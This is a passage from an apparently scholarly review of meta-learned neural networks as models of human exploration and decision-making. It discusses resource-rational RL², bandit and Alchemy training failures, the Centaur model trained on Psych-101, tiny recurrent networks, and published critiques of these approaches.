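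A second observation can distinguish these two explanations. Suppose the person sees 12 specimens, again with an average of 14.3 cm. Someone who expects species to be similar but uses all the data should now predict 13.9 cm. Someone who still gives the average the weight of one measurement should stay at 13.0 cm. The test works only if the researcher keeps the first repair to the model unchanged, because if the assumed limit or prior may change with each new experiment, no result counts against the model.

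Gershman (2019) discusses this problem for scientific theories in general. When a prediction fails, scientists can often save the theory by changing an additional assumption. Le Verrier and Adams explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet. Astronomers could test this proposal by looking for the planet, and they found Neptune. FitzGerald and Lorentz tried to save the ether, a medium thought to carry light, by proposing electrical effects of exactly the size needed to explain why an experiment had failed to detect it, but physicists eventually abandoned the ether.

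Binz and Schulz made the training payoffs noisier to bring their networks' behavior closer to that of adolescents, and they invented the training problems for the Iowa Gambling Task. Each step is reasonable on its own, but both rest on assumptions about the world people expect. Measuring how much noise people expect would test the first assumption independently.

The alien experiments offer more protection against adjusting the model to fit people's choices, because the experimenters changed what people knew. The simulations also used the same penalty in all three environments. But the later model comparison fitted the strength of the penalty to people's choices, which removed some of this protection. Researchers could restore it by estimating a person's limit in one condition and using that estimate unchanged to predict the person's choices in the other two.

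Jagadish and colleagues point out that training problems from a language model may already reflect resource limits, since the people who wrote the original text had limited resources themselves. For example, people may write mostly about simple relationships because these are common, or because complicated ones are hard to notice. A network trained without a limit could then inherit human limits through its training problems, so its success would not show that the environment alone explains human behaviour.

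### Choosing data and choosing a prior

In one of the 22 commentaries, Calderan and Visalli object that meta-learning has no special advantage when the true distribution of problems is unknown. Someone who trains a network has to justify the choice of training data just as much as a Bayesian modeller has to justify the choice of prior. The network's initial weights, the training algorithm and any limit on resources need justification too. Calderan and Visalli also point out that hierarchical Bayesian models can estimate their priors from data, and that some Bayesian methods use simulations instead of an explicit formula for the probability of the data.

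Binz and colleagues accept in their reply that meta-learned models have priors, but they argue that a network needs only samples from a prior, which is a much weaker requirement than a formula for it. Researchers can therefore measure the prior by collecting problems whose statistics match the real world, as Jagadish and colleagues tried to do. They can also ask people to generate samples of what they expect, as Kumar and colleagues did for the grids with a method called Gibbs sampling with people. Binz and colleagues add that hierarchical Bayesian models can construct priors only within a class of functions fixed in advance.

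The reply is right about the practical advantage of samples. Measuring a prior also makes it a claim that others can check, rather than a convenient assumption. But the researcher still chooses where the samples come from.

Jagadish and colleagues' work shows how much that choice can matter. They tried both GPT-4 and Claude 2, but GPT-4 often drew feature values from a uniform distribution and produced simple rules, such as whether two features add up to more than the third. In a small sample, the statistics of its category-learning tasks closely resembled those of a hand-made prior that ERMI was meant to improve on. The researchers rejected GPT-4 because its tasks lacked diversity. This is a sensible reason, but the two models' tasks still represented the everyday world differently, so the choice of Claude 2 needed the kind of justification that Calderan and Visalli ask for.

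The researchers compared the generated relationships with 60 real regression datasets and the category tasks with 28 real classification datasets, and found similar statistics. However, these datasets contain problems that interested data analysts, which are not necessarily the problems people meet every day. The researchers compared the tasks involving choices between options only with other tasks from the same language model. The prompts also began with a statement that a psychologist wanted to run an experiment. A language model trained on psychology papers might respond with the kinds of relationships psychologists use, or ones that people are known to find easy. Prompts about ordinary decisions, with no mention of psychology, would be a useful check.

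Asking people for samples of what they expect avoids guessing what the world is like. If a network trained on those samples behaves as people do, people may be acting consistently with their expectations. But this does not show that their expectations fit the world, as a rational analysis of their environment would require. The method is still useful for separating a limit from a prior, provided that researchers measure the expectations in one task and use them to predict behaviour in another.

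Even perfect samples would not give a network exactly the right prior. A finite collection contains few examples of rare problems. Among 10,000 tasks, a relationship with a frequency of 0.1 percent appears about ten times. The network's structure and training determine how it handles problems that the samples barely cover. Kumar and colleagues' networks are the clearest example, because they trained only on rule-based grids and still did better on grids without rules. This supports Calderan and Visalli's point that the samples are only one of several assumptions.

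Measuring the prior is harder still for exploration. Training a network to predict insect lengths requires only recorded lengths, but training one on bandits requires the reward for every option the network might choose. A diary of restaurant visits covers only the places the diner chose, and the diner probably had a reason for avoiding the others. A review site with ratings for every restaurant would be a better source, although the ratings come from different people. A language model could fill in all the rewards, but the researcher would again have to show that the invented restaurants resemble real ones.

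## Tests of the trained networks themselves

Even with the right training problems, RR-RL² can support a claim about people only if each network is the best learner its cap allows. The most direct check is to compare a network with a policy proven to be optimal. Researchers have done this on small problems for networks without a cap.

### Comparisons with known optima

Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 14 tasks with known solutions: ten prediction tasks and four two-option bandits. Each task lasted 20 steps. The prediction networks' outputs were almost identical to exact Bayesian predictions. The ten networks for each task differed early in training but ended close to the same policy. Networks also mastered some parts of a game before others, so a network whose training stops early may play some parts well and others badly.

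The bandit results are less conclusive. Several policies can be equally good in a bandit, so Mikulik and colleagues compared the networks' average reward, rather than their choices, with the optimal player's. This comparison can easily fail to detect a network that never explores, as the two-evening restaurant problem showed.

Mikulik and colleagues' optimal player also relied on the Gittins index. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) points out that a trained network can beat this index in short games by exploiting sooner. At the discount rate Mikulik and colleagues used (each reward counts 5 percent less than the one before), an untried option has an index of about 0.76, so the rule prefers it to an option known to pay off 70 percent of the time. On the last choice, this preference lowers the expected reward by 0.2, because the player has no later choice in which to use the information.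 An exact calculation would have avoided this problem, and it was feasible for the two bandits where options either succeed or fail, since 20 choices produce fewer than 9,000 belief states.

In the 100-choice games that Wang and colleagues used in 2016, trained networks earned more than UCB and Thompson sampling but less than the Gittins index. These results are averages for the best five of 100 training runs, which differed in their learning rates and discount factors. The researchers used half of the test games to choose the five and the other half to score them, so lucky games did not inflate the scores. But the scores still describe unusually successful runs. If run quality were normally distributed, the best five would average about two standard deviations above the mean.

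Binz and colleagues cite this study and the one by Duan and colleagues as evidence that meta-learned models closely approximate the Bayes-optimal algorithm in exploration tasks. That conclusion is reasonable for small bandits and unrestricted networks, but neither study tested networks with a cap on description length.

### A network that ignored what it had found out

Meta-learning has also failed badly, and the failures can look like the effects of a computational limit. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) introduced *Alchemy*, a video game in which players dip stones in potions to make the stones more valuable. The potions' effects stay the same for ten rounds and then change. There are 167,424 possible sets of rules, called "chemistries", which share some features. For example, potions come in pairs with opposite effects, so a player who has seen what the red potion does also knows what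 the green one does.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Player who knows the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Bayesian ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Best network, full game | 156.2 |
| Same type of network, simplified game | 155.4 |
| Player who uses potions at random | 145.7 |

Even in the simplified game, which had no images to interpret or movements to control, the network closed only 7 percent of the gap between random play and the ideal observer after a billion training games. Its actions revealed enough to work out the chemistry, but it didn't use this information. The ideal observer needed fewer potions in the last round than in the first, while the network needed just as many.

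The researchers added a side task to the training, in which the network had to report how many stones and potions of each kind were present. In the simplified game, networks trained this way scored close to the ideal observer, without any extra information during the test. This type of network could therefore play well, but it had not learned the strategy when trained on reward alone. Someone who saw only the first network's play could have concluded that it had too few resources to represent the rules.

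### Networks that never learn to explore

Training can fail in bandits too, if exploring means giving up reward at first. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, trained RL² on games of 100 rounds in which one option always gave a reward of 0.5. The other options' average rewards varied around zero from game to game. The best plan is to try these options, find one with high rewards and stay with it. Four of the five networks learned to take the sure option every time, which earned 50 per game. The fifth earned about 80, while Thompson sampling earned 123.

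The cause is the circularity described earlier, in which exploring brings no benefit until the network can use what it finds. Norman and Clune tested this explanation by changing the sure option's payoff to zero. RL² then explored much as standard bandit algorithms do and earned a high total reward, although this version of the game offered less reward. In the original version, longer training did not help. In two navigation tasks that posed the same problem, a method that rewards visits to new places and gradually withdraws that reward also performed poorly.

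Norman and Clune's solution is to train two policies. One is trained to earn as much as possible right away, and the other explores and is rewarded when its discoveries help the first. After training, they run the exploring policy for a fixed time and then switch to the other. This earned 128 in the bandit game. However, a psychologist who used this method would build in a sharp switch from exploration to exploitation, which is part of the strategy that training was supposed to discover.

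The same trap exists in the game that Binz and Schulz used to fit adults' choices. Suppose option A's average is known to be 5 points, nine choices remain, and the player has not tried B. B's average comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and one try reveals it. (In the real game, one try gives only a good estimate.) The expected totals are:

- stay with A: 9 × 5 = 45 points
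- try B, then take the better option: about 56 points
- try B, then choose at random: 20 points.

Trying B is worthwhile only if fewer than about 30 percent of the later choices are random. Early in training, a network will often choose more randomly than that, so it will learn from its rewards to stay with A. The networks with high caps evidently got past this stage, since they showed some directed exploration. It is less clear whether the networks with low caps explored little because of the cap or because they were still at this stage.

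These failures occurred with the training methods of 2021 and 2023, so they don't show what networks can learn today. They matter for RR-RL² because Binz and Schulz trained their networks in 2022 with the same general kind of method.

### Three causes of too little exploration

Suppose a researcher caps a network's description length, trains it and finds that it hardly explores. A person who explores equally little then seems to be making the best use of a small capacity. But the network's behaviour could have any of three causes:

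1. The cap rules out every strategy that explores more and earns more.
2. A better strategy fits within the cap, but training did not find it.
3. A better strategy would fit within the same cap in another type of network, but not in this one.

In the second case, the person resembles a badly trained network, which is no evidence that the person is doing as well as possible. In the third, the network may be optimal for its structure, but the researcher chose that structure and has to show that people share it.

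A limit can also make training harder, which makes the first two causes difficult to separate. Mikulik and colleagues noted that layers of three units would in principle be enough for their prediction tasks, but the smallest networks needed more training and improved more erratically. If every network gets the same amount of training, the smallest may therefore end up furthest from their own optimum. A cap on description length could have a similar effect, because the penalty applies throughout training and may make weights less precise before the network has learned to use them.

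Mikulik and colleagues also found that a network's architecture affected its performance. They replaced the recurrent networks with simpler ones that had no memory but received the last few steps as input. When these steps covered the whole game, the simpler networks had access to everything a recurrent network could remember. They then did almost as well as the recurrent networks on some tasks, but on others their performance levelled off.

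*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that people dislike unknown odds and are sensitive to risk, whereas Bayes-optimal agents maximize only the average reward. These attitudes, which none of these networks share, may also lead people to explore too little. Someone with plenty of capacity might avoid an untried option because of them, and a network with a low cap could still fit this person well. The study also describes ways to train networks that are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, so researchers could include one among the competing models.

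### Checking for a better strategy within the limit

Binz and colleagues call verifying meta-learned models an open problem, but add that verifying a solution is often easier than generating one. This is true without a cap, because a policy for a bandit game is optimal if no change to a single choice, in any belief state, would raise the expected total. This test doesn't work with a cap. The same weights then control many choices, so a better strategy might differ in several situations at once, even if no single change would help.

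For some simple limits, a researcher can try every strategy. For example, a learner in a two-option game might remember only its last choice and whether that choice paid off. It can face four situations, and it also has to make a first choice, so it has 2⁵ = 32 deterministic strategies, including win-stay lose-shift. The researcher can calculate the average reward of each one and check whether a network with the same restriction earns at least as much as the best, since any shortfall must come from the network's training.

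Nobody can list every strategy that fits into 100 nats of weights, but two other tests can expose a poor network:

- A network with a higher cap can do everything that one with a lower cap can. If it earns clearly less, training has failed.
- A researcher can first train a capped network to imitate a good policy, then continue with reward under the same cap. If it ends up earning more than a network trained only on reward, the latter was not the best within its limit.

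Neither test can prove that a network is optimal, because all the networks might have missed the same better strategy.

### Repeated runs and other architectures

Repeating the training with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the sequence of training games, shows how much the result depends on chance, but a few runs are not enough. If 80 percent of runs get stuck, as in Norman and Clune's bandit, three runs will all get stuck about half the time. Even ten will all get stuck about 11 percent of the time, leaving the researcher with ten networks that use the same poor strategy.

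The hypothesis is about the best strategy, so the researcher should keep the training run that earns the most in new games, not average over all runs. Choosing the run that most resembles people would be circular. Binz and Schulz's fitting procedure carries some of this risk because it picks the best-fitting cap for each person. If training failed at one cap and left a network with a poor strategy, and a participant happened to play that strategy, the procedure would select this network and count the participant as resource-rational.

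To test whether a strategy depends on the architecture, researchers have to train other types of network on the same problems with an equivalent limit, since repeated runs all share one architecture. Equivalent limits are hard to set because the zero point of the description length in RR-RL² is arbitrary. A limit of 500 nats, for example, may not restrict a recurrent network and a transformer equally. Researchers could instead compare networks that earn the same average reward. If different types of network explore in the same way at each level of reward, the strategy is less likely to be a side effect of one architecture.

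### Recovery tests

Even if every network is optimal, researchers have to show that they can identify a person's computational limit from their choices. In a recovery test, researchers simulate participants with known limits, then fit the models to the simulated choices as if they came from people.

The simplest test would be to simulate players with RR-RL² at a cap of, say, 500 nats and check whether the fitted cap is close to 500. A more demanding test would be to simulate players with a different limit, such as few memory units or short training. If RR-RL² fits these players well and assigns them a low cap, then a low cap in a real person is not specific evidence of limited storage.

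A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each person makes 200 choices, and the true limit predicts each choice better than a rival limit by 0.02 nats on average, about the size of RR-RL²'s lead over the hybrid model. The expected total advantage is 4 nats, but chance variation gives that total a standard deviation of about 2.8 nats, so the rival would still fit better for about 8 percent of people. With an average advantage of 0.005 nats per choice, that share would be about 24 percent.

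### Which checks the human studies ran

The table lists what Binz and Schulz report for the networks they compared with people.

| Check | What Binz and Schulz report |
|---|---|
| Description length matches the cap | Yes, in all three tasks |
| Reward rises with the cap | Yes, in all three tasks |
| Training has converged | Stated for all networks |
| Comparison with an exact optimum | None |
| Several runs for each cap | None; neighbouring caps serve as a substitute |
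| Several architectures | One architecture |
| Recovery test | None |

For the bandit task, they show the relation between cap and reward as a moving average over 50 networks, which would hide most cases in which a network with a higher cap earned less than its neighbours. They estimated uncertainty by fitting curves through networks with different caps, assuming that networks with similar caps behave similarly. This is a sensible way to describe the typical result of training near a given cap, but it does not identify the best strategy there.

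Convergence is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Norman and Clune's networks converged on always taking the sure option. Wang and colleagues (2016) rewarded varied choices early in training, which helps to prevent this. Binz and Schulz's published pseudocode contains no such reward, although drawing new weights for each game adds some variety.

An exact check would have been feasible for the main task if the payoffs were replaced with successes and failures, because a game with two options and ten choices then has only 715 belief states. Researchers could then compare networks with high caps to the exact solution choice by choice. If even these networks fell short, the results for lower caps would call for more caution.

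Other studies in this research programme ran some of these checks. Binz and colleagues trained a network on the insect example 30 times and compared its predictions with the exact answer. They also report that the alien study compared its network with another method of approximate inference. Agreement between two approximations is reassuring, particularly if they work differently, but both could still be wrong.

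### Finding out what a network does

A network is harder to check than a Bayesian model because it comes without a formula for its strategy. Binz and colleagues note that researchers have used the formulas of Bayesian models to derive new predictions, which they then tested in experiments. With a network, researchers first have to work out the strategy from its behaviour or internal activity.

Researchers can test a trained network with attribute weights, as in the alien study, or with a regression, as in Binz and Schulz's study. They can also put it through a psychology experiment, as they would a human participant.

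In the Alchemy study, Wang and colleagues wrote two simple programs to play the game, identical except that only one included the rule that potions come in opposite pairs. The program without the rule predicted the original network's actions better. When the researchers gave a network the ideal observer's beliefs as extra input, the program with the rule predicted its actions better. Like the regression, this comparison can detect only the kinds of knowledge that the researchers thought to test.

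Unlike with human participants, a researcher can repeat a situation for a network with only one thing changed. In the horizon task, the researcher could keep the forced choices and the draw of weights the same and switch the network's game-length input from "short" to "long". Any change in the network's next choice would then be due to the length of the game alone. People remember earlier games, so experimenters have to average over many trials to estimate the same effect.

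Looking inside a network can be misleading. Mikulik and colleagues trained a separate network to translate between the activity of their meta-trained networks and the statistics that an optimal player keeps, such as each option's successes and failures. They checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation from network to optimal player worked very well, but the reverse worked less well, probably because the networks also stored unnecessary details, such as the order of events.

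In the bandit tasks, however, the states of untrained networks could often be translated about as accurately as those of trained networks. A large random network tends to respond to each history with a different pattern of activity, from which a translator can recover the counts. Showing that a network has learned to use the counts therefore requires matching outputs as well as finding the counts in its activity.

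### How much structure to build in

In *The meta-learning toolkit needs stronger constraints*, one of the 22 commentaries, Grant (2024) argues that these models inherit the benefits and drawbacks of connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units. Grant proposes using evidence from across the cognitive and computational sciences to constrain both the training and the finished models. Independent evidence would help with the problem of architecture by leaving researchers fewer designs to choose from.

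In their reply, Binz and colleagues agree that architecture matters and discuss the alternative that Grant emphasises, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). MAML's outer loop finds good starting weights. Unlike RL², a MAML network then learns each new problem by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce its errors. They say that MAML has many, though not all, of the advantages they claim for meta-learning, and they want future research to test which type of meta-learning describes people better.

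The insect example shows how such a test could work. A simple learner might start at 10 cm and move 69 percent of the way towards each new measurement, the optimal step for the first one. It would predict 14.3 cm after lengths of 16, 12 and 15 cm, but 14.9 cm if they arrived in reverse order, because the latest measurement has the most influence. The Bayes-optimal prediction is 13.8 cm in both cases. MAML does not have to learn this crudely, but a learner that adjusts its weights after every observation can easily develop such order effects.

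Binz and colleagues also argue that training data matter more than researchers once thought. They cite comparisons of vision networks in which the data affected how well the networks matched human brain activity or judgements much more than the architecture did. These comparisons are less reassuring for models with a tight cap. Different architectures may reach similar solutions when they have ample capacity, but under a cap the architecture helps determine which strategies fit.

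Order effects would be a good place to look for such differences in human exploration. Zhang and Yu explained the strong influence of recent outcomes on choices in bandit games by assuming that people expect payoff rates to change. A learner with a fixed step size would show the same influence without that belief or any cap on description length.

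## Networks trained on human choices instead of reward

Researchers train RR-RL² on reward and compare it with people only afterwards. They can also train a network to predict people's next choices. Such networks often fit people better than hand-written models do, but this fit is a different kind of evidence from a match between people and RR-RL².

The training objective is the one from the insect example, with human choices in place of insect lengths:

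maximise the average of log q(next human choice | task, choices and rewards so far).

By Aitchison's theorem, the best possible q is the posterior predictive distribution for the next choice. A perfectly trained network would therefore be Bayes-optimal at predicting people's choices, but not necessarily at earning reward. If people regularly make choices that forgo reward, the network should predict those choices.

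### Centaur and Psych-101

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on human choices. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. It records each person's session as text, including the instructions, the choices and any feedback. To build Centaur, they took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained extra weights equal to about 0.15 percent of the original number. Only the words that stood for human choices counted towards the training score.

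The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on these participants' choices was 0.44 nats, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for hand-written models. These losses correspond to average probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57 for the choice the participant made. Binz, Akata and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, gives the loss for each task, and the table converts some of these losses to average probabilities.

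| Task | Centaur | Llama | Hand-written model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.744 | 0.682 | 0.658 |
| Four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs | 0.495 | 0.414 | 0.405 |
| Iowa Gambling Task | 0.411 | 0.372 | 0.315 |
| Horizon task | 0.668 | 0.592 | 0.698 |

Centaur did better than the hand-written model on most tasks, but not on the horizon task. The only other exception in the preprint's table is a grammar task, where the difference was small.

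The comparison also favours Centaur because each hand-written model had a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could infer each person's habits from the earlier part of the session. Suppose half of all people repeat their last choice 90 percent of the time and the other half do so 50 percent of the time. A model with one shared repetition rate gives the actual choice an average probability of 0.54 at best, while a model with a separate rate for each person reaches 0.60. This gain of 0.10 nats per choice is close to Centaur's average lead over the hand-written models and requires no better theory of how people learn.

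Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on Maggie's farm, a three-option version of the horizon task. Psych-101 contains no three-option bandit tasks. Centaur's loss was 0.42 nats, compared with 0.62 for Llama, so what it learned from human choices carried over to a new game. The hand-written model's loss was 0.98, only slightly better than 1.10 for random guessing, but it was a weak baseline because its parameters came from the two-option game.

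### Networks small enough to read

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted a separate recurrent network to each animal or person. Many had only one to four units, of the same type as the 128 in RR-RL². A network retains information from earlier choices and rewards only in the activity of these few units, so researchers can plot how that activity changes.

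In three animal tasks, the tiny networks predicted held-out choices better than the more than 30 hand-written models they were compared with, including ideal Bayesian observers. In one task, two monkeys chose between an option rewarded 70 percent of the time and another rewarded 30 percent of the time, and the rates swapped without warning. A network with two units predicted their choices best. In three human tasks, the best networks had 5 to 20 units, but even those with two to four did better than hand-written models with the same number of internal variables.

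To interpret a one-unit network, the researchers plotted how much its preference changed after each kind of outcome against the preference itself, measured as the log odds of choosing A over B. In the monkeys' task, a Bayesian player treats a failure at A like a success at B, because each raises the log odds that B is better by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A failure at A should therefore strengthen an existing preference for B. In the network fitted to one monkey, such a failure instead moved the preference towards indifference, as simple trial-and-error learning would.

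A two-unit network showed a pattern that the hand-written models did not include. After a failure, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues tested this hypothesis by adding the drift to a hand-written model, which then predicted choices almost as well as the network.

The method needs a lot of data. The networks outperformed hand-written models only with 500 to 3,000 choices per individual, while each of Gershman's participants made 200. To reduce the data needed from each individual, the researchers trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a tiny one to imitate its predictions for one individual. For one mouse, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. However, each tiny network partly reflects the choices of others.

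Behaviour can be simple because the player has few resources or because the task doesn't require more. The Bayesian player in the monkeys' task also needs only one variable, the belief about which option is currently better, so a small number of units is not evidence of limited resources.

Ji-An and colleagues also applied their plots to a network trained on reward, with no cap on description length. In its task, the first choice usually led to one of two states, each with its own changing reward rate. The trained network's preferences changed much like a Bayesian player's and differently from those of animals in the same task. Before training converged, the network's preference changes resembled no known model. Plotting RR-RL² the same way at several caps would show whether a tighter limit brings the networks closer to the animals. This would be a more detailed test than comparing average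 fits.

### What each kind of fit can show

Suppose people tend to choose the option on the left, although its position has nothing to do with reward. A network trained on human choices will learn this habit because it helps predict those choices, whereas training on reward does not favour it. A good fit by a network trained on human choices is therefore compatible with almost any explanation of the behaviour, including that people explore badly. A good fit is more surprising when the network was trained on reward, since its training included no human data. One explanation is that people and the network have found similar solutions to the same problem under similar limits.

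Choice-trained networks are still useful as a benchmark. RR-RL² gave the choices of Gershman's participants an average probability of 0.749. If a choice-trained network reached 0.80 for new players of the same game, RR-RL² would be missing something predictable, such as a habit or a different limit, while a score of only 0.75 would give little sign that it was missing anything. The reanalysis by Ger and colleagues included a network trained on human choices but not RR-RL², so the gap between the two is still unknown.

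The benchmark gives a lower bound on how predictable people are, because a better model may exist. In the horizon task, for example, a hand-written model predicted people better than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues estimated an upper limit on predictability for two experiments in which they could treat choices as independent. Centaur exceeded this limit by using a person's other choices as context. When it had to predict each choice separately, it only matched the hand-written models, at about half the estimated limit. Such a limit is difficult to estimate for bandit tasks because each choice depends on earlier ones.

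Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated as good or bad. The researchers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model, which generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. This rule fitted better than three published strategies, but worse than Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the rule did, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two parts of the rule fitted as well as Centaur (AIC 71.7 against 72.5).

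The researchers concluded that people combine simple heuristics instead of weighting and adding all the ratings, but their formula also weights and adds all four ratings. One heuristic gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the other weights them equally, so an even mixture gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. The main difference is that the strategy they rejected used weights fixed in advance. Centaur helped them find a better description of the choices, but it did not explain why people would use those weights. The alien study used capped networks to address that kind of question.

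### When a network plays by itself

A model can predict each choice well from a person's real history and still behave unlike a person when it has to continue from its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a rule that repeats the last choice with a probability of 0.99. If someone chooses A 55 times, notices that B has become better and then chooses B 45 times, the rule gives these choices an average probability of 0.945. But when the rule generates all the choices itself, it switches about once in 100 choices, regardless of the rewards.

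Namazova and colleagues tested how well Centaur predicts people's choices and how it behaves when it plays by itself. In the horizon task, it predicted people about as well as a hand-written model. When it played by itself, it did not reproduce the effect of game length, and its choices did not improve over the game as people's do. In a task where the better option changed halfway through, some of the players Centaur simulated never switched. That task compared Centaur with a simulated learner, so the horizon task is stronger evidence about people.

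Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task and reported human-like results. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8, a difference statistically within a margin of 3 points. Its level of directed exploration was similar to people's. But if the options' averages differ by about 15 points, random play earns about 50 points and perfect play about 57, so very different strategies can score within 3 points of each other.

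The two findings on exploration may be compatible, because a network that favors the lesser-known option equally in short and long games shows directed exploration but not the strategic kind. The RR-RL² networks did show strategic directed exploration when they played on their own. On this test, training on reward reproduced an important feature of human exploration that training on millions of human choices apparently did not.

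### What Centaur's predictions depend on

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed information from Centaur's input in four tasks where it had done especially well, including a bandit whose options had related payoffs. When they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J", Centaur still predicted people better than the hand-written models in all four tasks. When they left only the earlier choices, it still did better in two of the four.

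Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The first test is weak evidence for this, because a reader could often work out the game from the remaining record of choices and rewards. The order to answer "J" is a better test, because a person who followed it would behave very differently. The last test shows that much of Centaur's advantage in some tasks can come from patterns in the choices alone. But Centaur also used the rest of its input, since it predicted best with the original text. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's creators had not answered questions about the study when the article was published.

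By contrast, Wang and colleagues' reward-trained network played no better than chance without reward information, because a network can do well in a new bandit game only by using what it learns about the options. A network trained to predict human choices may need to learn only that people tend to repeat their earlier choices.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues tested whether Centaur's results require a model trained on human choices. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task, in which a first choice leads, with some probability, to one of two further choices. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models not trained on the task also matched human brain activity to a similar degree. A non-significant difference does not prove that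 two models are equally good, but the results weaken any inference from Centaur's fit to how it works internally.

Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of crediting a system with the same mechanism as people because it produces the same output. They propose judging models by their generality and how closely their structure matches the mind's, as well as by performance. The fallacy is just as possible with reward-trained networks, because RR-RL² could choose as people do and still compute its choices differently. Its match with people supports a claim about the problem they solve and the limit they face, but provides little evidence about the steps they use to reach a choice.

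### Prediction and explanation

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition because it proposes no mechanism. A theory should rule some behaviour out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall simply because time has passed, but Centaur could learn this pattern if the training data contained it.

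This objection applies less to RR-RL². If people reliably preferred options that never gave a reward, Centaur could learn to predict that preference. A network trained on reward should learn to avoid those options, unless its cap were too tight for it to learn much. Binz and Schulz can still change the cap or the training problems after a poor fit, but they can't train the preference into the network directly.

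Orr and colleagues also dispute the preprint's claim that Centaur meets most of the psychologist Allen Newell's criteria for a theory of cognition. One criterion is rational, adaptive behaviour. The preprint argues that Centaur is rational because language models implicitly perform Bayesian inference when they learn from their input. But even perfect Bayesian inference about the next human choice would reproduce people's mistakes. Orr and colleagues reply that "bounded rationality" means something only if the bounds are specified. Centaur has no specified bounds, whereas RR-RL² has an explicit limit, although it is debatable whether people have that limit.

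Another objection is that Centaur receives a text description of each task, while people may have seen the task as pictures and performed it under time pressure. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody tested people on the text versions for comparison. Reward-trained networks have a similar problem, since they receive exact payoffs as numbers, while people have to read them from a screen.

Bowers and colleagues' *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) adds that Centaur lacks basic human limits and has not faced severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it did not work like a person. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Bowers's team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. RR-RL² may fail similar tests, because its cap does not limit memory during a game. Bowers and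 colleagues had already called for severe tests of networks that recognise objects in 2023, according to Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026).

Binz and colleagues claim less for Centaur than some of the criticism suggests. In their 2025 article, they describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, and they suggest using it to plan experiments and to find behaviour that existing theories miss. Using it to find such behaviour is reasonable even if Centaur works nothing like a mind. Planning experiments is riskier, because researchers would have to rely on Centaur's behaviour when it plays by itself.

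### People and language models against an exact optimum

Researchers can also compare people with language models that had no special training on human choices. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) does so with a game about gathering information. One of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 tries, which earn nothing, and must then name the biased button. Certain buttons are unavailable on some tries.

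The best possible player would succeed in 67.8 percent of games, according to an exact calculation. People succeeded in about 61 percent, as did the best language models. Guessing would succeed in 25 percent.

The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be the biased one. Suppose button A has shown red once and the player has one try left. Pressing A again raises the chance of a correct final answer from 37.5 to 44.2 percent. Pressing an untried button leaves it at 37.5 percent, because neither colour would give the player a reason to switch from A. An uncertainty bonus, as in UCB, could therefore make a player's exploration less informative in this game.

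Guiomar and colleagues separated losses caused by poor sampling (pressing the wrong buttons) from those caused by poor inference (drawing the wrong conclusion from the results). When language models reasoned at length before answering, their inference losses fell by 10.9 percentage points on average, and their sampling losses by only 3.0. Several models then matched or exceeded people at inference, but every model sampled worse than people. A language model can therefore get a score similar to a person's even though it explores worse and reasons better. The models included GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which newer models have since surpassed, so the gap in sampling may have narrowed.

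People fall about 7 points short of a player with unlimited computation. Guiomar and colleagues described this shortfall with parameters for forgetting, choice biases and other departures from the optimum, but did not test whether people made the best use of limited resources. Researchers could use their game for such a test by training networks on it with reward alone, checking that networks without a computational limit reach 67.8 percent, and seeing whether limited networks lose points in sampling and inference in the same proportions as people.
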